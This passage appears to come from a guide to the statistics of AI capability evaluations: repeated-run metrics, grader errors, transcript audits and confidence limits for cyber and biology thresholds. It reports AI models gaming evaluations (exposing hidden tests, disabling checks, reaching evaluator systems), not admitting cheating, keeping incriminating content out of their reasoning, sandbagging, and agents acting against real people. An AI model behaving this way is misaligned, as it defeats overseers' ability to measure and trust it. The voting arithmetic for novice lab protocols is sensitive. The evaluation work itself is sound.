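Thinkingbox repeats the same task, with some variation in what the simulated user says. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varies the questions as well. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout.

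The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all versions of a question, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points.

Four tries at each of four versions make 16 answers. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. An average of 86% when all 16 must be right would mean that the errors cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model will interpret laboratory photographs as consistently as it interprets written protocols.

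Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the test good at finding unreliability, but it also selects questions that models are unusually likely to get wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how consistent models are on easy questions in general.

### Taking a majority vote

Under consensus@k, a model answers a question k times and the evaluator scores only its most common answer. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the model has. On a question with two options, if a model is right on 60% of attempts, its majority answer is correct 68% of the time with five attempts and about 87% of the time with 31. If it is right on 40% of attempts, the figures are 32% and 13%.

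When a task has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. A model that is right on 30% of attempts and spreads its errors over dozens of different answers will win nearly every vote over many attempts. If a model is right on 40% of attempts but gives the same wrong answer on 50%, it will nearly always lose such a vote, despite its higher pass@1.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, found stable errors of this sort in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 50 times on each problem and looked for problems where it was right at most 10% of the time but mostly repeated the same answer. They read the 18 they found and judged eight to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct. On the other ten, a vote among the model's answers would most likely have selected a wrong one.

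Consensus@k is the relevant score for an actor who can ask many times but can't check the answers, which could include a novice in a laboratory. A model's repeated answers will seldom agree on every detail of a long protocol, but the novice could put each decision to a separate vote. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices between two options, and the model is right 60% of the time on each. Asking once per choice gets all ten right 0.6% of the time. Taking the majority of 31 answers for each choice raises this to about 25%.

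The earlier argument for discounting rare successes in biology is therefore weaker when the right answer is the most common one. It still holds when a model gives the right protocol once in twenty attempts and makes the same plausible mistake in the other nineteen. An evaluator can distinguish these cases without extra runs by publishing how often each answer occurred.

### More tasks or more runs

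An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more tasks and running each task more often. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average score into two parts. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance = τ²/M + w/(MN).

Here τ² is the variance in true success rate across tasks, and w, the run-to-run noise, is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the w term.

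The steady model has a τ² of 0.25 and a w of zero, and the erratic model has these values swapped. With 100 tasks and one run of each, both models have a standard error of 5 points. Running each task ten times cuts the erratic model's standard error to 1.6 points but leaves the steady model's at 5. Testing 1,000 tasks once each uses the same number of runs and cuts both models' standard errors to 1.6 points.

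By a rough estimate from the published Thinkingbox results, differences between tasks account for about 85% of the variance for Astra and just under half for Kimi-K3. One run per task would have given both models a standard error of 2.2 points. Twenty runs reduced it to 2.0 for Astra and 1.6 for Kimi-K3. The 19 extra runs per task added little to the precision of Astra's average, but they did show which tasks it solved every time.

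New tasks cost money to write, so one run per task is rarely the best plan. If writing a task costs r times as much as running it once, the formula implies that the most precise average for a given budget comes from

N = √(r × w/τ²)

runs per task. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, w is twice τ². If writing a task then costs as much as 50 runs, the best choice is ten runs per task. For a model with Astra's split, it would be about three.

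This rule applies when the threshold concerns a broad skill and the tasks are a sample of it. If the threshold depends on a few particular tasks, such as attacks on one type of industrial controller, the evaluator should use most of the budget to run those tasks repeatedly. Differences between tasks then add no error, because the evaluator isn't generalising to other tasks. Estimating pass^k without the shortcut also requires at least k runs per task.

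The formula assumes that runs are independent, and evaluators should check that assumption. Zhang and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst scores across 50 runs on GSM8K. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap was 2.3 points, about what the formula predicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 18.6 points, about six times the prediction. Something such as a technical fault probably affected entire runs, and adding tasks would not have averaged out its effect.

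Turning off random sampling, so that a model always picks its most probable next word, removes most of the noise but changes what the test measures. Every run is then the same, so pass^k equals pass@1 for every k. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% without sampling but averaged 29.0% with it. If the actor would use the model with sampling on, the evaluator should test it that way.

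### Allowing for a short record

A perfect record over a few runs can look more conclusive than it is. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^20 is 100%, and its standard error, estimated the usual way, is zero. But a model with a true success rate of 95% would still succeed in all 20 runs more than a third of the time.

Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative that deals with this by describing each success rate with a probability distribution. In a simple version, the evaluator starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After c successes in n runs, the expected success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). For 20 successes in 20 runs, this is about 95%, and the expected chance that the next 20 runs all succeed is 21/41, or about 51%.

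These figures depend on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, which raises the 51% figure to about 71%. Li and colleagues used this prior to sort possible training tasks by difficulty, so that a task with no successes in a few runs wouldn't automatically count as impossible.

The Bayesian estimate doesn't reward consistency by itself. If every task has the same number of runs, the simple version ranks models in the same order as pass@1 and gives the steady and erratic models the same average. Its advantage is that it shows how uncertain each estimate is. An evaluator who cares about consistency would still have to calculate pass^k from the distributions.

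### When pass^k misleads

For any model that sometimes fails, pass^k falls towards zero as k grows.

| Success rate on each attempt | pass^5 | pass^20 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | Practically 0 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Practically 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A low pass^k doesn't show that a model is harmless. A model that breaks into a network on 80% of attempts has a pass^20 of only 1%, but it would still be useful to most attackers. A developer could make almost any model look unreliable by choosing a large enough k, so evaluators should choose k based on the threat before they see the results. A model can also easily lower its pass^k on purpose. If a model that could always solve a task deliberately failed one run in twenty, its pass@1 would drop by only 5 points, but its pass^20 would drop from 100% to 36%.

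A benchmark's average pass^k also isn't the chance of completing a procedure with different steps. Suppose a model always gets five of ten steps right and gets each of the other five right 80% of the time. It completes the whole procedure 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but its average pass^10 is 55%, because its pass^10 is 100% on the first five steps and 11% on the others. For a procedure with known steps, an evaluator should multiply the steps' success rates or test the whole procedure.

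Repeating an identical prompt can also make a memorised answer look like a dependable skill. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability (whether a model behaves the same way when a prompt is rerun) from perturbation stability (whether it does so when irrelevant details change). A model that has memorised the solution to a hacking challenge will have a pass^k near 100% on the original but may fail when the file names or network addresses change. Reordering the answer options is a similar test for multiple-choice questions. Neither test will expose a shortcut that works on every version, such as exploiting a flaw in the grader.

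In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness (how well a system copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the consequences of its failures are). They warn that making a model more capable doesn't automatically make it more reliable.

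Predictability can matter as much to an attacker as consistency. If the model could recognise in advance half of the attempts that would fail and drop them, the intruder in the earlier example, who risks capture, would get in 51% of the time instead of 34%. Neither pass@k nor pass^k would reflect that improvement if the evaluator counted the dropped attempts as failures.

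## Checking that correct results were earned

Neither repetition nor formula scoring can expose a model that always finds the answer key. More runs only measure more precisely how often the grader passes its work. If a model truly succeeds on a share p of attempts, and the grader wrongly passes a share f of the failures, the recorded success rate is

p + (1 − p)f.

With p = 5% and f = 2%, this comes to 6.9%. Another thousand attempts would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%. To separate real successes from false ones, evaluators have to look at how the model reached each answer.

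### How false passes add up

False passes hardly matter for a model that usually succeeds. If p is 90%, the same grader records 90.2%. They matter much more when a task is hard and the model gets many tries. Suppose a model can't do a task at all. The chance that the grader passes at least one of 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

so an evaluator who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would credit this model almost two-thirds of the time.

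The 64% figure applies when the grader's errors are spread randomly across attempts. If the grader instead passes every answer to one task in fifty and makes no errors on the others, its average error rate is still 2%, but a model with no ability gets credit for only 2% of tasks, however many attempts it makes.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early account of this limit. The researchers had models write short programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor.

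If a model generates programs until one passes the tests, that program is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the chance that a wrong program passes. With f at 2%, this probability is 72% when p is 5% and 34% when p is 1%. Allowing more attempts doesn't change these figures, so a weak model may never match a single attempt by a strong one. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one, the best number could be zero.

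An evaluator who knows f can recover the true rate by applying the guessing correction with f as the floor. But f depends on the model as well as the grader, so an error rate measured on one model may be wrong for another.

### Audits of passing code

Some of the best measurements of false passes come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and the projects' own tests grade the fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of passing fixes were wrong, and that counting them as correct raised the scores of the tools it studied by 6.4 points on average. The estimate comes from a fairly small sample of 77 suspicious fixes, which reviewers checked by hand and of which they judged 22 incorrect. Half of those 22 passed every test the developers had written, so running more of the existing tests would have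 missed them.

METR (2026) applied a stricter standard by asking whether a project's maintainers would accept the fix. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. METR doesn't present this as a basic limit on the models' ability, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Maintainers may also reject code that works but is badly written. An attacker has little reason to care about that, so the 11% is the more relevant kind of figure for a hacking threshold.

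OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to each task's code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while the agent-assisted review judged 200 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so some faults could have been missed.

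The two reviews differed most on tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%. Other tasks had the opposite fault. Their tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct work could fail and a model could look weaker than it is. An evaluator who audits only the successes will correct undeserved passes but leave these undeserved failures in the score.

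### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during an attempt. Reading a few at random is unlikely to reveal rare cheating. Hamin and Edelman found a minimum rate of successful cheating of 0.3% on Cybench. At that rate, someone who read 100 transcripts would have a 74% chance of seeing no example, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. At the 4.8% they found on CVE-Bench, about 60 would be enough for the same chance.

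*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked large numbers of transcripts for cheating. CAISI gave AI reviewers a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude and a general category for anything else. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. In some simple cases on SWE-bench Verified, models looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, or disabled the checks that their work had to pass.

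Rare successes are quick to audit. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts, the evaluator has only one transcript to read. It's worth reading because a grader that wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts would, on average, pass one attempt in 50 even if the model had no ability.

Tests with low scores are worth checking for leaks too. OpenAI read transcripts from its protein-binding test and found that a variable name revealed how many answers were correct. OpenAI reports that the released version of Astra scored 0% on that test, so the leak could not be inferred from the score.

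Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating attempted it in some cyber evaluations. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that it had tested on examples people had already identified. It treats the rates as lower bounds. Its staff also review transcripts by hand for published capability results.

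One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Evaluators could deliberately include a few impossible tasks, in a secure environment, because any recorded success on them must be false.

### Tightening the grader and running the task again

If the transcripts reveal a weak grader, the evaluator can fix it and regrade the attempts. OpenAI did something similar with SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in the software that runs code on web pages. The model submits a demonstration of the flaw, and the benchmark's public grader runs it on versions of the software with and without the repair. OpenAI found that this didn't reliably establish which flaw had made the demonstration work, so it added an AI agent that reads the model's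 transcript and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the demonstration from working.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it checks success in two ways. The model must retrieve a secret that the target generates afresh, so it can't rely on a memorised answer. An AI judge must then confirm that the attack used the intended flaw rather than an unrelated bug or shortcut. OpenAI also used a version that stays offline during each run, which prevents the model from looking up a solution.

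Some graders can't be repaired. OpenAI retired a test of designing DNA sequences because its grader was a model that predicted how strongly each sequence would bind to a protein. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell real skill from imitation of the grader's mistakes. Its newer biology tests compare answers with unpublished laboratory measurements.

Astra's attacks in ExploitBench worked, so a better grader wouldn't have helped. OpenAI suspected that Astra had remembered past cases, so it built a second version using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, compared with 100% on the original, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

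Recall may explain only part of that drop. The original score combines five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results only as code-execution rates. If 39% is a single-attempt rate and every flaw is equally hard, Astra would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92). The newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. To measure the effect of recall, an evaluator would need to use the same scoring method for old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

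Rerunning a task can also confirm a doubtful success. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. Experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

### Requiring correct reasoning

In mathematics, a grader can usually tell whether the final answer is right, but not whether the model guessed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@k to address this. The metric uses the pass@k formula, but counts an attempt as a success only if its final answer is right and a judge approves the chain of thought (CoT), the text in which the model works through the problem.

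Suppose a model gets the right answer in four of ten attempts, and the judge approves the reasoning in one of those four. Pass@5 is 0.98, while CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@k to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the original model caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained version stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which the original model couldn't have seen in training. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on a set that included many physics questions.

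They also found models that were reliably right despite flawed reasoning. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still rejected the reasoning in a substantial share of those answers.

All of this depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges by damaging 720 correct solutions in known ways. In one version they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, in another they changed only the final answer, and in a third they replaced the right answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared. The table shows how often each judge accepted each version. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

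| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning did not measurably affect any judge's verdicts, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges rejected most solutions where only the final answer was wrong, but they accepted more when the wrong number appeared throughout, even though more of the reasoning was then incorrect. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. That check is of little use in CoT-Pass@k, where the judge receives only solutions with the right answer.

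Taşaltı and colleagues did not check each edit by hand, so some of the changed numbers may have been in side remarks that didn't affect the argument. They also didn't test the largest frontier models as judges. Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a reasoning score until its judge has passed a test like this one. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how it responds to deliberate errors and report the judged score next to ordinary pass@k.

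That comparison shows that the judge now adds little. On average, CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points lower than pass@64 for older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points lower for newer models with up to 9 billion parameters. The main judge approved 95% of the newer models' right answers, compared with 62% for the older ones. The judge's errors also compound over repeated attempts, as the grader's do, because at k = 64 one approved solution is enough to earn credit for a question. If a judge wrongly approves 10% of flawed solutions, a model with 30 lucky answers to the same question has a 96% chance of getting at least one approved.

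Even a perfect judge could assess only what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead anyway. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model might also solve a problem properly but explain it badly, and an evaluator who then withheld credit could miss a real capability. For tasks that involve tools, the record of the model's actions is usually better evidence than its explanation.

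### Reclassifying a success before discarding it

An attacker doesn't care whether a break-in uses the flaw the test designer had in mind. So when an audit finds that a model succeeded by an unintended route, the evaluator should ask what ability that route required before deleting the result.

| What the transcript shows | Credit for the intended skill | What else it may show |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a different real flaw | None for the named flaw | Skill at breaking into similar systems |
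| It recalled a past case | None for finding new flaws | A threat to systems that nobody has updated |
| It looked up the solution | None | A threat where real solutions are also public |
| It broke into the test's own systems | None | Intrusion skill, and willingness to exceed its instructions |
| The grader passed a wrong answer | None | Nothing, unless the model deliberately fooled the grader |

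CAISI's reviewers could mark a result as an "unintended solution" as well as assign it a type of cheating, which makes this kind of sorting easier, but it still takes judgement. For example, crashing a server with a generic attack shows that a model can cause disruption, but it takes less skill than exploiting the flaw in the task, and many existing tools can do it.

Evaluators should also consider more than whether an action helped with the task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Such actions earn no credit on a test, but what the agents managed to do is evidence about the harm they could cause outside testing.

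How an evaluator counts runs in which a model cheated can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model had revealed hidden tests in one task and extracted source code describing the expected answer in another. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if every detected cheating attempt counted as a failure, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate.

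Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Rerunning those tasks with the loopholes closed would have been more useful than choosing among the numbers, though it would have taken more time.

If evaluators can't rerun a test, they can publish separate success rates for the intended route and for any route that worked. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym includes only attacks through the intended flaw. That is the right number for judging whether Astra can exploit a particular weakness, but someone defending a real system would also want to know how often Astra got in some other way.

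## Judging the score against a safety threshold

Suppose an evaluator has 2 genuine successes in 10 runs after the audit, and the threat requires a success rate of 30%. The model's observed rate of 20% is below that, but a model with a true rate of 30% would get 2 or fewer successes in 38% of such tests. The evaluator needs a rule that accounts for the number of runs, and should write it down before testing.

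### What to fix before testing

1. **The number of tries.** The evaluator estimates how many attempts the actor could make and whether the actor could recognise a success.
2. **The required success rate.** This is the rate per attempt at which the actor's overall chance of causing harm becomes unacceptable, given that number of tries.
3. **The tolerated chance of each wrong verdict.** A 5% chance of a missed capability is a common choice, but not a law of nature. The evaluator also needs to decide how often a harmless model may fail to get a clean verdict.

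These choices determine how many runs the test needs and how many successes would be enough to reach a conclusion. After the runs, the evaluator compares a confidence limit with the required rate.

### Upper and lower confidence limits

A one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is the highest success rate that is plausible given the results. If the model's true success rate were that high, it would score as low as it did or lower 5% of the time. The lower limit is the lowest plausible rate, at which the model would score as high as it did or higher 5% of the time.

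If a model fails all n runs, its upper limit u satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the model fails all n runs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 26% for ten runs. If it succeeds in all n runs, the 95% lower limit is 0.05^(1/n), or 74% for ten runs. For mixed results, the evaluator adds up the binomial probabilities of every score at least as high as the one observed. A model with a true rate of 50% would succeed at least 9 times in 10 with probability 11/1,024, or 1.1%, and at least 8 times with probability 56/1,024, or 5.5%. At the 5% significance level, 9 of 10 therefore supports a true rate above 50%, but 8 of 10 is slightly too weak.

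| Successes in ten runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 4% | 51% |
| 3 | 9% | 61% |
| 5 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 30% | 85% |
| 8 | 49% | 96% |
| 9 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 74% | 100% |

An evaluator can rule a danger out if the upper limit of the plausible success rate is below the rate the danger requires, and rule it in if the lower limit is at least that rate. If the required rate is 30%, no successes in ten runs rules the danger out, six or more rule it in, and one to five leave the question open.

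How a developer treats an inconclusive result can matter more than the arithmetic. If it treats one to five successes as safe, it will clear a model with a true rate of 30% about 95% of the time. If it treats them as dangerous, it will raise a false alarm 65% of the time for a model with a true rate of 10%. OpenAI took the cautious approach in August 2026, when it restricted work with Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

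### How many runs a verdict takes

Ruling out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Ruling out 5% takes 59, and ruling out 1% takes 299. The number of failures needed is about 3 divided by the rate. At 99% confidence, the numbers for 10% and 1% rise to 44 and 459.

The table applies this to the three actors from the earlier threshold examples, assuming the evaluator considers a 50% chance of the actor succeeding too high. For the procedure with ten unchecked steps, testing the whole procedure is easier than testing each step.

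| Actor | Required rate | Enough to rule the danger out | Enough to rule it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 50 free tries and can check each | 1.4% per attempt | 213 straight failures | 2 successes in 25 runs |
| Risks a 10% chance of capture with each failure | 9.1% per attempt | 32 straight failures | 4 successes in 10 runs |
| Must complete ten steps without checking any | 50% for the whole procedure | At most 1 success in 10 runs | 9 successes in 10 runs |

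If an actor has 50 tries, an evaluator needs far fewer runs to show that a model is dangerous to the defender than to show that it is safe. A budget of 25 runs can be enough to show the danger, but not to rule it out.

The minimum number of runs also gives harmless models little chance of being cleared. Suppose the requirement is 10% and a model's true rate is 5%. It will fail all 29 runs, and so be cleared, only 23% of the time. Clearing it 80% of the time, while keeping the chance of a missed capability at 5%, takes roughly 190 runs, with up to 12 successes allowed.

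Evaluators can also invalidate the calculation by using the results to decide when to stop. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of failing 29 times in a row. If an evaluator discards each block of 29 runs that contains a success and starts again, the chance of wrongly clearing the model within five blocks is 21%. Keeping all the data but adding runs after a success causes a smaller error. One success in 46 runs is enough to rule out a 10% rate if the evaluator planned 46 runs from the start. If the evaluator planned 29 runs and extends to 46 only after seeing a success, the chance of wrongly clearing the model is 7% instead of 5%.

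Evaluators can still save runs if they set the stopping rule in advance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that stops running a task when the plausible range for the score is narrow enough, or when more data no longer changes it. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* explains the statistics behind the tool. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, including MATH and GPQA Diamond, optstop saved 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the score estimates.

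Stopping because the range is narrow is risky when successes are rare. About 30 straight failures leave a range only 10 points wide, yet a model with a 1% success rate would produce that result about three-quarters of the time. AISI therefore designed the tool to require more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. For a requirement of 1.4%, an evaluator would do better to plan for the 213 runs. Evaluators can first try the tool in "shadow mode", where it reports what it would have saved but doesn't stop anything.

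### What an upper limit leaves out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main example is the increase from 5% to 100% on Meta's cybersecurity tests. With the better setup, a single attempt reached 71%, so most of the increase came from the setup rather than from retries. Running the original test more times would only have confirmed the 5% score.

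AISI has found the same problem with computing budgets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on six hacking tasks that would each take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that higher limits also change how fast the best models appear to improve.

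A confidence limit accounts only for chance in the runs, so it applies only to the setup and budget the evaluator used. It is therefore necessary but not sufficient for ruling out a danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse by human attackers if they were better than those attackers at getting results from the model. Evaluators may have an advantage if they can use a version of the model without safety training or train the model further for the task. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases its weights.

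Barnett and Thiergart are more confident about lower bounds, and write that a completed task conclusively establishes a capability. That is true only if the audit has ruled out leaks and grading errors. Correcting for luck also cannot reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed Cooling Tower, a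 range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run on its hardest range, with 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the one-sided 95% limits for each result.

| Model | Range | Completed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
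| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78% | 100% |

Even three successes in ten would meet the threshold for an actor who can try 50 times without penalty, because at the lower limit of 8.7%, that actor would get in at least once 99% of the time. For the actor who risks capture, the lower limit for 3 of 10 falls just short of the required 9.1%, while the lower limit for 6 of 10 is well above it. Neither result supports a claim that the model usually succeeds.

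The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower make an improvement more likely, since the earlier version never finished that range. The earlier version got stuck in the office network, so its failures are little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

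Zero Energy has no planted way in and stronger defences than The Last Ones. Both Astra models still usually succeed on it, as the lower limits of 76% and 78% on their success rates show. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Even five straight failures would put the upper limit on its success rate at 45%, well below GPT-6 Astra's lower limit. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

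GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving it out is reasonable if the fault was as likely to interrupt a run that was going well as one that was going badly. But longer runs are more likely to be interrupted, and runs that are going badly may take longer, so leaving out interrupted runs can make a model look more reliable than it is. Counting this run as a failure would reduce the limit from 76% to 66%, which would still meet a 50% requirement.

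Confidence limits don't account for other problems that affected every run equally. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. No security team was watching for the models, and AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

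All 23 successes were also on one network, so the limits don't show what share of well-defended networks the models could break into. If a model broke into nine out of ten different networks of this kind, AISI could conclude that it would succeed on more than half of similar ones. Building them would take a lot of work, since Zero Energy alone took five months to design, build and secure. Part of OpenAI's definition of Critical capability concerns "many" hardened systems, and results from one network can't establish that a model meets it. Another criterion, as Thesis9 describes it, is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The successes on Zero Energy are good evidence of that ability, and AISI concludes that its results support OpenAI's rating.

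More runs on the same network would be fairly cheap. Showing that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate exceeds 95% would take 59 straight successes, which would cost about $10,000 at the median of $168 per success that Constantin reports. The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes is the fastest of the 12 runs, and the median was 15.4 hours. The fastest time matters to a defender facing an attacker who can launch a dozen copies at once, but someone paying for a single attempt would typically wait about three times as long.

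### Five tasks, three verdicts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model five hacking tasks with ten runs each. After auditing the successes, the evaluator has these results.

| Task | Successes in ten runs | Solved at least once? | Supports a rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a known flaw | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Exploit it | 8 | Yes | No |
| Gain full control of the machine | 3 | Yes | No |
| Move to a second machine | 1 | Yes | No |
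| Copy files without raising an alarm | 1 | Yes | No |

The evaluator considered three possible rules:

- On average, the model succeeds in at least half its runs. The average is 23/50, or 46%, with one-sided 95% limits of roughly 38% and 54%. The result is **undecided**.
- The model solves at least three tasks at least once in ten runs, as in Anthropic's original rule. It solved all five, so it **crosses the threshold**.
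- On at least three tasks, the results support a success rate above 50%, which takes nine successes in ten. The model managed this on one task, so it **doesn't cross the threshold**.

The rule based on ten tries fits an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the target and easily see what works. The average fits a criminal who attacks many targets once each, needs only one of the five skills for each target, and needs each skill equally often. The reliability rule fits someone who has one chance at each task and can't repair a failure.

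The second verdict is fairly secure because the rule requires only three tasks, so the verdict doesn't depend on the last two. On the third task, even the lower limit of 8.7% gives a 60% chance of at least one success in ten runs. A single success in ten, as on the last two tasks, is consistent with a true rate of only 0.5%, which would give a 5% chance.

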